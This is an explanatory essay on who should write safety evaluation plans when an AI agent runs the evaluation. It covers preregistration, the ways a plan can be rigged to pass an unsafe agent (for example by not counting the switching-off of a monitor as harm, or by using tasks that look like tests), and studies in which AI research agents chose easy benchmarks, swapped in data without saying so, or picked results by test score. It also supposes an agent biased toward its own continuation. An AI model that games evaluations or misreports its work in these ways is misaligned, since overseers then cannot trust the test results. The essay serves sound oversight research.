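# Who should write the evaluation plan when an AI carries out the evaluation

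## What an evaluation plan fixes, and the roles around it

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a test that helps a developer, regulator or customer decide whether the model is acceptable to use. Somebody gives the model a set of tasks, records what it does, scores the records and compares the score with a standard. Another AI system can do much of this work, including launching the runs, collecting the logs, doing the statistics and drafting the report. That system is usually an agent, which is a language model with access to tools such as a command line that works through a long job with little supervision.

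An evaluation plan, written before the test, sets out the claim, the tasks, the measures, the sample size, the result that counts as a pass and the analysis. Preregistration means putting that plan, before the results exist, in a dated record that nobody can silently change. The Australian Treasury's *Preregistration and pre-analysis plans* makes the same distinction in its guidance for randomised trials, where evaluators write a step-by-step plan and then enter it in a public registry that timestamps it.

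### What preregistration was meant to stop

Medicine adopted registration first. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American public registry, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Psychology and economics followed after the replication crisis, when researchers repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same result. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported that 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the repeats.

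Critics came to blame ordinary flexibility in analysis more than fraud. After seeing the data, a researcher drops some odd cases, tries a different outcome and keeps the version that works. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher checks it against twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher reports only that outcome, readers will think the risk of a false alarm was 5%, when it was about thirteen times higher.

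Naming the outcome in advance keeps the false positive rate at 5%. It also makes the test confirmatory, meaning that the hypothesis and the analysis were set before the data existed. In exploratory work, the researcher looks for patterns in the data and forms a hypothesis, which then has to be tested on fresh data. Both are legitimate, but presenting exploratory work as confirmatory is a problem.

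Psychologists who are free to choose how they test and report tend to find effects that do not exist, but in safety testing, developers with the same freedom tend to miss real effects, because they usually hope to find that nothing bad happened. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, lists some of the ways this can happen, such as reporting only the benchmarks on which the system does well, drawing comparisons only when they are favourable, and choosing the most flattering metric.

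Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is what we would expect if preregistration works, but researchers who volunteer to preregister may also be more careful, and a simple comparison cannot separate the two explanations. AI safety has few preregistered studies to compare. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), itself a preregistered study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in the field. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the United States standards agency NIST says that consistent evaluation practices in general are "only beginning to emerge".

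### The parts of a plan

In an invented example, a company wants to release a coding agent and needs to know whether it takes harmful actions while it works, such as deleting files outside its assignment, switching off a monitoring tool or copying passwords to an outside server. The coding agent is the system under test. A different agent, the executing agent, will run the test. A reasonable plan might look like this.

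| Part of the plan | What it fixes in the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a harmful shortcut is within reach, the coding agent takes one in fewer than 1 run in 100 |
| Tasks | 300 programming jobs, drawn at random from a larger pool, each with a harmful shortcut available |
| Prompts and settings | The exact text of every instruction, the model version, the tools, the randomness setting, the limits on time and length |
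| Number of runs | One per task, 300 in all, with no second attempts |
| Measure | The share of runs with at least one action from a written list of harmful actions |
| Scorer | A named model with a fixed prompt reads every log; two engineers check 60 logs drawn at random |
| Pass threshold | The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that share lies below 1% |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the test machine fails before the agent's first command; spare tasks replace them. Refusals count as harmless, but more than 30 of them void the test |
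| Deviations | The executing agent logs every change with its date and reason, and reports the result with and without it |

The lines of the plan depend on one another. If the coding agent takes no harmful action in 300 independent runs, the upper end of the interval is just under 1%, and the agent passes. One harmful action raises it to about 1.6%, and the agent fails. So with 300 runs, the 1% threshold in practice allows no harmful actions. With 100 runs, the upper end would be near 3% even if the agent took no harmful action, so no system could pass.

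Published guidance recommends much the same contents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators by a group of government-backed institutes, advises them to settle first why they are testing and then define precisely what they mean to measure. It also recommends checking any automated scorer against human judgements on a representative sample, which is the job of the two engineers in the example. It does not cover tests of agents or tests of how a model tends to behave, and the running example is both, so its advice applies only by analogy. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) is closer to the example. It covers tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour, and recommends that evaluators register the categories of harm, the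 rate of harm the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment.

The scorer deserves close scrutiny because *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent safety finding or reverse it. In the example, a scorer that reads only the agent's final message would miss a password the agent copied halfway through.

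### The extra choices in AI experiments

Vaccaro's paper is about behavioural experiments in which AI agents take the place of human participants, but a safety test of a coding agent has the same anatomy. Her catalogue of the choices open to the experimenter runs from the model to the final write-up. Some are familiar from psychology, such as which cases to exclude. Others come with the technology:

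- the wording of the prompt, where small changes can shift the output a good deal
- the model version, which a provider may alter behind an unchanged name
- the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is
- the budget of text, turns and tool calls, which can change the strategy an agent adopts as well as its average score
- the parsing rules, by which a program turns free text into a countable answer
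- the treatment of refusals and failed runs, which an experimenter can retry, exclude or score.

To show how these choices multiply, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. She crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of one experiment. On her index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Results ranged from below zero to above 1.0. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between the models, and Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration rather than a study of anchoring. But it shows that an experimenter who reports only one combination of choices can arrive at almost any conclusion.

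The low cost of AI experiments makes this worse. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit and pay more people. But Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering a run that costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit how many versions researchers tried, and something has to replace that limit. She seems right about safety tests, where a reader who doubts the result often cannot rerun the test because the model or the tasks are not public.

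Her registration template therefore asks for the exact model versions, settings and prompts. Researchers who use a model as a scorer also commit to its version and prompt. All researchers state the main outcome and the decision rule, and separate confirmatory from exploratory analyses. They list every variant they intend to try and promise to report them all. If the design has stages, they write the rule for moving between stages in advance. They also attest that data collection has not begun.

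The template also covers the history of pilot tests: how many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro includes this because researchers could otherwise explore widely, find the set-up that works and register only that. Disclosure makes doing so riskier, but she concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie. An executing agent could likewise run a hundred private pilots in an afternoon and register only the set-up that worked, and the dated record would look no different.

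### The PREP-Eval protocol

PREP-Eval arranges these commitments into six phases. In the first, evaluators set goals, separating the project's purpose from its technical target, because many evaluators start with what to measure and never say why. They also decide which parts of the work AI will carry out and consider whether their expectations about the outcome may bias the design. In the second phase, they survey the available methods, choose one for a better reason than its popularity, and specify the analysis. The third phase produces the plan: someone drafts it, the team comments, someone gives final approval, and the evaluators deposit it in a time-stamped repository. Phases four to six are data collection, analysis and conclusions. The last step is a second registration, this time of a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

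The protocol deliberately lets evaluators return to an earlier phase, adjust the procedure after a pilot, or revise the analysis after a first look at the data, provided they document what they changed. Carro and colleagues call deviations "completely acceptable" if the evaluators can explain them clearly. This is sensible for the small and medium-sized teams they mainly have in mind, but in a test with a pass mark, a lot depends on whoever judges the explanations. The paper leaves who receives and manages registrations out of scope. There is also no evidence yet that the protocol changes what evaluators find. Five of its six worked cases fit the phases to completed studies, and the sixth is hypothetical.

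### Who does what

Five roles surround a plan, and one party can hold several of them.

- The plan author decides what the plan says.
- The approver reads the plan before registration and can send it back.
- The executing agent runs the tests and the analysis.
- The scorer decides, run by run, whether the system under test did something harmful.
- The interpreter says what the result means for the claim, and so for the release.

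In the running example, a single AI agent could fill all five roles. It could also only carry out the evaluation, while an engineer writes the plan, an outside body approves it, a different model scores the logs and a safety committee reads the outcome.

Accountants call this way of splitting a sensitive job "separation of duties." A clerk who approves invoices does not also issue the payments and reconcile the bank statement, because someone who did all three could pay a false invoice and hide the loss. The arrangement does not depend on suspecting the clerk, and it also catches honest mistakes, since an error has to get past a second person who did not make it.

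*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents that do research, applies the idea to part of the chain by separating the research from the scoring. Registration fixes the task, tools, budgets, stopping rule and statistics before the run. A separate evaluator guards the private reference data and keeps the final scores sealed until the agent's chosen output is frozen. Every audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if it never finishes, so quietly restarting after a bad run uses up more of the allowance. These rules would work equally well whether a person or the audited agent had drafted the registration.

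The roles matter more when the executing agent is closely related to the system under test. The two may be the same model, or models that one company trained on much the same data, or the system under test may be the executing agent's successor. Training could have left a model with a preference about the outcome, such as that it, or models with its dispositions, stay in service. Whether a given model has such a preference and acts on it is an empirical question. But similarity between the two can bias a test even without such a preference. If training taught both models that switching off a noisy monitor is good practice, the executing agent may leave that action off the list of harmful ones and not notice the omission.

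A company that wants to ship its coding agent also has a reason to prefer an easy test, whether its staff or its software writes the plan. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* says that "no methodological reform resolves" this conflict of interest, including preregistration. It proposes independent evaluators, whose distinctive job would be to judge whether the design is good enough to support the claim.

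Whoever writes an evaluation plan can affect how good a model looks by choosing what to measure. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman describes a model that forecasts how often people will re-post a social media message. With the same data and model specification, it is close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a message will reach ten re-posts, because hardly any message does, but it explains about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. A researcher could register either question a year ahead and follow the plan exactly. Hullman, who helped design a preregistration template for this kind of work, says that registering doesn't guarantee that a measure captures what it should, and that the practice is "still an honor system".

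Preregistration controls when someone makes the choices, but it leaves open who should make them. In the running example, the date stamp would prove that the list of harmful actions, the 300 tasks and the 1% line all existed before the first run. It would prove this equally well if the executing agent had chosen all of them, knowing roughly how the coding agent would behave.

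## How a plan fixed in advance can still be written to pass

Preregistration gives less protection if the plan's author can guess the results. Someone who knows the coding agent in the running example well, and wants it to pass, could proceed like this:

1. Form an expectation of how the coding agent will behave, from earlier versions, published results or private trial runs.
2. Look through the tasks, measures and thresholds that a reader would find reasonable, and choose the combination that the coding agent will most probably meet.
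3. Register that combination.
4. Carry out the plan exactly and report the result, with no deviations.

An auditor who compares the final report with the registration will find that they match.

Honest authors also form expectations about the results before writing a plan, so doing this is not a sign that the plan was written to pass. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025), an econometrics paper, describes the honest procedure formally. Before seeing any data, a researcher uses her beliefs about an unknown quantity to calculate the average risk of each candidate analysis, which is roughly how wrong she expects it to be. She then registers the analysis with the lowest average risk. If she instead minimised the chance that the system fails, the same procedure would produce the most lenient plan available. The registration contains only the analysis she chose, so a reader cannot tell which of the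 two quantities she minimised.

### Runs and thresholds

Suppose the company can tolerate harmful actions in 1% of runs and the coding agent's true rate is 3%, so it should fail. One author registers a plan for 50 runs that lets the agent pass with up to 2 harmful ones. If the runs are independent, the chance of exactly k harmful runs in n is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p is the true rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With 50 runs at 3%, the chance is 21.8% for no harmful runs, 33.7% for one and 25.6% for two, so the unsafe agent passes about 81% of the time.

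Another author registers 500 runs and allows 5 harmful ones. An agent with a 3% rate of harmful runs will average 15 and has a 0.25% chance of passing. But this plan often fails borderline systems that the company can tolerate. One with a true rate of exactly 1% fails 38% of the time.

| Plan | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% | If it is 1% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs, up to 2 harmful | over 99.9% | 98.6% | 81.1% |
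| 500 runs, up to 5 harmful | over 99.9% | 61.6% | 0.25% |
| 300 runs, none harmful (the running example) | 54.8% | 4.9% | 0.01% |

Under the strictest plan in the table, a system five times better than the company requires fails almost half the time. An author can therefore argue in good faith for a more lenient plan, so it is hard to object to a plan just because it is lenient.

Two harmful runs in 50 is a rate of 4%, and few readers would accept that as evidence of a rate below 1%. But the lenient plan, which passes this result, can be presented as a standard significance test. Suppose the author takes "the system is safe" as the hypothesis to be rejected, at the usual 5% level. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% produces two or more harmful runs in 50 about 8.9% of the time, and three or more only 1.4% of the time. The test therefore fails the system only at three or more harmful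 runs, the same threshold as in the lenient plan.

In the running example, the burden of proof is instead on the company, which has to show that the rate is below 1%. A registration could truthfully describe either version as "a one-sided test at the 5% level". If the system is presumed safe until the data show otherwise, a small test also makes an unsafe system more likely to pass. With 500 runs, the same rule would allow 9 harmful ones, and the 3% agent would pass only 6.7% of the time.

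### Choosing among defensible measures

Most safety properties can reasonably be measured in several ways. For the coding agent, an author could count runs with any harmful action, count only irreversible actions, average a severity score, ask reviewers whether a user would object, or compare the agent with its predecessor. Suppose the unsafe agent has an independent 20% chance of passing on each of these five measures. An author who picks one blindly passes it 20% of the time. An author who foresees all five results can pass it unless it would fail on every measure, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The same formula applied to the useless drug with twenty outcomes, but here the author chooses the measure before there are any data.

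Real authors will usually gain less than this. Measures computed from the same logs tend to agree, and if all five always agreed, choosing among them would gain the author nothing. Authors also predict results imperfectly. Suppose the author is right 82% of the time about whether a given measure would pass the agent, and picks at random among the measures they expect to pass it (or among all five, if they expect none to). The unsafe agent then passes about 46% of the time, more than twice as often as if the author had chosen blindly.

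### How well an author can foresee the results

The 82% comes from Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs on eight tasks, carried out the changes, and asked five current models to predict the new scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its R² was 0.49, meaning that its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the real outcomes. Bansal and colleagues show that, under a simple Gaussian model, picking the option with the best prediction gives on average √R² times the gain from picking the truly best one. For Opus 5.5, that is about 70% of the gain.

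It is unclear how far this carries over to safety measures. The tasks were data-science competitions, and accuracy varied a lot between them. For the same model, R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. All five models also underestimated large changes, but that would matter less to an author looking for a measure that passes, because they mainly need to rank the measures correctly.

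AI models are also getting better at predicting experimental results. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement about which experiments are worth running, reports that models have closed half the gap between the error of a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the error that no forecaster could remove. It projects that they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030 if the trend holds. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested 13 models on more than 2,600 records of past AI experiments. They found that giving a model research knowledge could improve its ranking of proposed changes more than switching to another model or letting it reason for longer. An executing agent that has run a company's evaluations for a year may have plenty of relevant knowledge.

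Someone planning an evaluation of misbehaviour may need no forecasting skill to choose a measure that a new model will meet, because the previous model's figures already provide much of the necessary information. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI on forecasting how often a new model would misbehave after release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds more closely than simply assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. But a preregistered test found no overall advantage, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

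An author who relied on the simulation's forecasts would sometimes be badly wrong. The forecast for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1, was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

### Routes to leniency

The choice of tasks is probably the easiest place to hide leniency, because any test has to leave out most possible tasks. Suppose half of the company's programming jobs are short and half are long, and the coding agent takes harmful actions in 0.2% of the short ones and 5.8% of the long ones, an average of 3%. If the plan draws 300 jobs at random from the whole pool and allows no harmful runs, the agent has about a 0.01% chance of passing. If the plan draws only short jobs, the chance is about 55%. The plan's author could truthfully defend this choice by saying that short jobs are cheaper to run and easier to score.

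Running too few trials hides rare behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. These figures measure different things, because the second counts a request even if 9,999 of its answers were harmless. But a plan's author could defend either as "the share of harmful requests that the model complies with", and a 5% threshold would pass the model on the first and fail it on the second.

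A plan can set a low level of elicitation, which is the effort evaluators put into bringing a behaviour out. If the coding agent only tries to switch off a monitor after an hour of failed attempts, a ten-minute limit will make it look safe. A plan can also fix the wording of requests, and Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes work out that they are being tested and behave differently, so artificial tasks may also make a model more likely to pass. A plan's author who expects this can register tasks that look like tests.

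A plan with a strict sample size and threshold can still pass a harmful agent if it defines harm too narrowly. Suppose that in 2.4% of runs the coding agent's only harmful action is to switch off a monitor, and in another 0.6% it does something else harmful. If the author doesn't count switching off a monitor as harm, the measured rate is 0.6%, and the demanding plan of 500 runs with at most 5 harmful ones passes the agent 92% of the time. If the author does count it, the rate is 3% and the agent passes 0.25% of the time.

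The plan can also replace an absolute standard with a comparison. If the pass threshold is "no more than two percentage points worse than the current version", and the current version's rate is 2%, a new version with a rate of 3% passes. Successive versions could each pass while the rate rose by up to two points every time.

Private pilot runs help with all of these routes, because the author can learn from them which choice will work. Preregistration usually guards against this by requiring fresh official runs. An author who repeats the same pilot until it comes out clean then gains nothing, because the luck will not carry over. But fresh runs offer no protection when the pilots reveal real differences between tasks or measures. For example, the coding agent will most likely do nothing harmful in a hundred short jobs, but will do something harmful about six times in a hundred long ones.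 An author who sees this and registers the short jobs keeps the advantage however many fresh runs follow.

### Evidence from drug trials

Drug companies have long designed tests of their own products, and many of those tests use the weak kind of comparison described above. In a non-inferiority trial, a new treatment succeeds if it is no worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. In an equivalence trial, it must also be no better by more than a stated margin. Someone must choose the existing treatment, the outcome and the margin before the trial starts, and a wide margin makes success easier.

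Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, randomly sampled half of the trial reports published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 patients. Industry had funded 57 of the non-inferiority and equivalence trials, and 55 of those (96.5%) favoured the experimental treatment. Across all funders, 75 of 85 did, which leaves 20 of 28 (71%) for trials without industry funding. Superiority trials, in which the new treatment has to do better than the old one, succeeded in 159 of 233 cases (68%). After adjusting for trial design and size, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding.

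About 86% of the industry trials appeared in a public registry, compared with 74% of those funded only by non-profit bodies. After adjusting for funding and design, Flacco and colleagues found no significant association between registration and favourable results. They recorded only whether a trial was registered, not how much of its plan the registry entry fixed. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a sponsor can register a favourable design and then follow it.

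It fits other ideas as well. Flacco and colleagues list four explanations and say that nobody can currently work out how much each contributes:

- companies may run better trials, which genuinely succeed more often
- they may fund only the trials that earlier, smaller studies suggest will succeed
- they may choose outcomes, comparators and other features that secure a good result
- they may leave unfavourable trials unpublished.

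A company can use foresight to choose a favourable trial design or to fund the trials most likely to succeed. Only the first is leniency in the sense used here, because the second is a choice about which drug to test, and a good drug would pass a strict trial too.

The difference between funders may not hold up either. Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, replied with 175 comparisons of their own, from trials published between 1993 and 2009. The experimental treatment came out favourably in 145 of them (83%), with no important difference between industry and other funders. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found more positive results with industry funding overall (85% against 67%), but no significant difference among trials that used an active treatment as the comparison.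 The safer reading is that a non-inferiority design usually produces a pass, whoever pays for the trial, so anyone who wants a pass has a reason to choose that design.

These studies also cannot show who wrote the plans. Flacco and colleagues counted a trial as industry funded if, for example, a single author held shares in the company. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, a 2007 study of trials of statins (a class of cholesterol drugs), Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues found that only 20 of 95 industry-funded reports disclosed what the sponsor had done. Under the current guidance on reporting randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, authors should state the funder's role in the design, partly so that readers can judge whether the comparison treatment was relevant.

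### Deliberate leniency, habit and the wish to please

An author who is deliberately lenient follows the four steps at the start, having a goal, expecting certain results and choosing accordingly. But a plan can be just as lenient when its author does none of this.

Researchers can write a plan that is too easy to pass just by copying earlier ones. Non-inferiority trials, for example, set a margin for how much worse a new treatment can be and still pass. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification for the margin in 62 of 114 trials. Another 24 gave none in documents where it should have appeared, and the rest had too little documentation to tell. Among trials that measure deaths, *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* found only one protocol that defended its margin on clinical grounds. The others cited earlier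 studies with the same margin or gave no reason. The paper also describes a review of 67 such trials in which the margins ranged from 0.4% to 19%. Most of these researchers probably didn't want to pass a bad treatment, but they needed a number and took one from earlier trials. A language model trained on thousands of published evaluations could copy their usual sample sizes and definitions in the same way, including the weak ones.

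An author can also write a lenient plan to please the person who asked for it. Developers train AI assistants partly on people's approval of their answers. If a release manager asks for "the evaluation plan for Friday's launch", an agent may infer that a pass would be welcome and favour measures that produce one, even if it has no stake in whether the coding agent ships. A junior employee might do the same for a manager without quite admitting it.

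Experiments on AI agents' choices could show how often they do any of these things. An unsafe system is equally likely to pass whatever the author's motive, but the motive affects what might help. An author that omits something out of habit will probably do so in plan after plan, and may correct the omission when asked to justify it. An author that wants to please the company might write a stricter plan if the request did not reveal which result the company hoped for. Neither step would do much about an author that weakens the plan deliberately, because it can supply a plausible justification and already knows which result it wants.

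### The Kasy and Spiess model

Economists have analysed the deliberate case mathematically. Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, treat it as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that work well even when the people subject to them have their own interests and private information. Their model has a decision-maker, such as a drug regulator, and an analyst, such as the manufacturer. The analyst always wants approval, and the decision-maker wants to approve only good drugs. They act in a fixed order:

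1. The decision-maker commits to a rule that turns any plan and any report into a decision.
2. The analyst, who has some private knowledge, sends a plan.
3. The analyst sees the results that are available and chooses which of them to report.
4. The decision-maker applies the rule.

An earlier version of *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) explains that the analyst makes no commitment as such. The plan binds the analyst only because the decision-maker has promised to judge the report by it. In the running example, a registered plan has little force if the safety committee will accept a different analysis when the registered one goes badly.

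The analyst in this model can hide results but cannot falsify them. The analyst also has what Kasy and Spiess call plausible deniability, because the decision-maker does not know which results exist. A missing result may mean that nobody ran the experiment or that it came out badly. A decision-maker who knew which results existed could demand all of them and refuse approval if any were missing. Leaving pilots unreported depends on the same deniability. A company that automatically logs every run its executing agent makes has removed much of that deniability, at least for runs on the company's own machines.

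Without a plan, the analyst can report only the helpful results, as in the case of the useless drug. Kasy and Spiess give an example with up to ten independent estimates of an effect that is really zero. A reader who takes the report at face value is misled close to 50% of the time. Requiring all ten estimates would protect the reader, but the reader would then hardly ever detect a real effect, because some estimates are usually unavailable for innocent reasons. A plan lets the analyst say in advance which estimates will exist, and the reader can hold the analyst to that list.

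A plan helps only when the two parties want different things and the analyst knows something the decision-maker does not. Kasy and Spiess prove that if they want the same thing, the decision-maker can get the best possible decision without any plan. The earlier version of their paper adds that when the analyst has few choices and little private information, the decision-maker may be better off not asking for a plan. But the model assumes an analyst who calculates perfectly, so it does not cover the possibility that an AI with no interest in the outcome writes a lenient plan out of habit.

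For hypothesis tests, the best rule is for the decision-maker to set a ceiling on the false positive rate and let the analyst register any test that stays under it when no results are missing. If results do go missing, the decision-maker assumes the worst about them. In a safety evaluation, a false positive means passing a system that ought to fail. The safety committee might set the tolerable rate of harmful runs at 1% and require that any system at or above that rate have at most a 5% chance of passing. The plan's author could choose any plan within those limits, and missing runs would count as harmful.

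Under this rule the author's interest in passing does little harm. The 50-run plan and the plan of 500 runs with 5 allowed both break the 5% limit, and the 50-run plan passes a system with a true rate of 1% almost every time. The running example's plan of 300 runs with none allowed is permitted because it passes such a system 4.9% of the time, as is a plan of 500 runs with at most 1 harmful, which passes it 4.0% of the time. An author who believes the true rate is 0.2% will prefer the 500 runs, because they raise the system's chance of passing from 55% to 74%. The committee should prefer them too, because they pass a safe system more often and a system at 1% slightly less often. An author who knows the true rate is 3% gains nothing from knowing it, because no permitted plan passes such a system more than 5% of the time.

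This is also an argument for letting the interested party write the plan. In an extension of the earlier version, the analyst should write it because the analyst knows which results are informative and the decision-maker does not. A committee that wrote the whole plan itself would lose that knowledge.

The guarantee depends on an assumption that safety evaluations often break. Kasy and Spiess assume that once the true state of the world is given, the analyst's private knowledge gives no further information about the results. This holds if the author knows only that the coding agent is unsafe, but fails if the author also knows that the severity score will miss the problem, as the author who reached 67% in the example with five measures did. Similarly, the committee can calculate the leniency of "500 runs, at most 1 harmful" only if it knows what counts as harmful and trusts the count. If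 the list of what counts as harmful omits monitors, the calculation will be correct, but not for the property the committee asked about.

Kasy and Spiess note other limits of their model. It has no reviewer who could ask for more results, and no future dealings in which a reputation could suffer. It also assumes that no data are falsified, which is a lot to assume when the executing agent both wrote the plan and keeps the logs.

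## What AI research agents do when they choose their own measures

The analyst in Kasy and Spiess's model wants approval and works out the best way to get it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on whether AI agents behave this way. In each, agents chose their own test data, measures or rule for reaching a conclusion. Most of the tasks came from machine learning or social science, so applying the results to safety testing takes some judgement.

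### Picking four benchmarks out of twenty

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, pick easy benchmarks (datasets with a standard way of scoring). Both systems can take a research task from the first idea to a written paper without human help. A system might pick an easy real benchmark only because it is popular, so the researchers invented a task that no training data could contain.

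In this task, a program sees rows of symbols, each a shape in one of four colours. It has to accept the rows that meet every condition in a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" and "an even number of squares", and reject the rest. Luo and colleagues built 20 of these benchmarks, each harder than the one before because it had a more complicated rule, a larger set of symbols or longer rows. They gave the benchmarks random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. Next to each name, the system saw an invented "best published score", which was higher for the easier benchmarks. It then had to choose four benchmarks to test a method on before it had developed the method.

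Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list. It did so in 779 of the 945 runs in which it made a choice (82%), whereas a random choice would pick those four about once in 4,845 runs. The order changed every time, so this habit did not favour easy benchmarks. The rate was still 80% when the researchers removed the published scores.

The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, made almost half of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups when it could see the published scores, and chose about evenly across the groups when it could not.

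| Difficulty of the benchmarks chosen | Published scores visible | No scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

These percentages cover only about a third of the research ideas the system produced, because it did not name benchmarks for the rest. Still, the system's behavior is quite close to the first steps of writing an evaluation plan in order to pass it. The published score gave the system a rough forecast of how well any method would do, and its choices followed that forecast before it had run any experiments.

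The experiment cannot show why the system preferred benchmarks with high scores. It may have favored them because success would be easy, or because it took a high score as a sign of a well-made benchmark. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who lacks the skill to find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Taking the first four items on a list looks like a lack of skill, but preferring benchmarks with high scores could be either problem.

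In the running example, the figures an author sees while writing the plan matter. An executing agent who writes the plan knowing how often the previous coding agent misbehaved on each type of job is in the same position as The AI Scientist v2 with the scores visible. Hiding the scores removed the preference in this experiment, but an evaluation author often needs earlier figures, for instance to work out how many runs the test requires.

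### Two measures that disagree

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems would pick the measure that made their results look better. They defined two versions of accuracy for the symbol task. In the first, a row with four different shapes counts four times as much as a row with only one shape, and the second does the same with colours. Both are reasonable, and they give almost identical results on clean data.

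The researchers then corrupted the test data so that the two measures would give different scores. In one version they mislabelled 30% of the rows with the most shapes, which lowers the shape measure more than the colour measure. In the other they did the same to the rows with the most colours. A simple program they used as a check scored 68.0% on the shape measure and 71.5% on the colour measure in the first version, and 66.6% and 61.6% in the second. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher figure.

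Agent Laboratory did not do this. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure in the other three, where it was the more flattering one. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs and only the less flattering one in two. In the other 16, it replaced both with a different standard measure or one it had made up. Luo and colleagues conclude that they found arbitrary choices but no evidence of deliberate misuse, and these results support that conclusion.

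This is only partly reassuring, because neither system could have known in advance which measure would come out higher. The logs show that Agent Laboratory chose its measure while writing its plan, before it had any results and without knowing that some of the labels were wrong. It therefore did not switch to a better-looking measure later. But a system has to predict the results to write a plan designed to pass, and the experiment does not show what Agent Laboratory would have planned if it had been able to do so.

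In a further experiment, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. But the AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. In those runs and a fifth, it had either used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. It had not looked at the test answers. Agent Laboratory also substituted data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours whatever gets a high score quickly. An executing agent that behaved the same way might replace the 300 programming jobs in the plan with a few simple ones that it wrote itself.

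### Choosing once the results are in

Both systems have a component that scores candidate experiments and decides which one to develop or report. To see what influences its choice, Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five candidates from each that ranked in the same order on every kind of data. They then reversed the test scores and left the other scores unchanged, so the candidate that had done best in development now had the worst test score. In sound machine-learning practice, the reversal should not affect the choice, because researchers set test data aside for one final check and do not use it to choose between methods.

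Reversing the test scores greatly affected which candidate the systems chose. Agent Laboratory picked the candidate that did best in development in 78.5% of 200 trials before the reversal and in 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%. That system had never chosen the candidate that did worst in development, but chose it 49% of the time once that candidate had the best test score.

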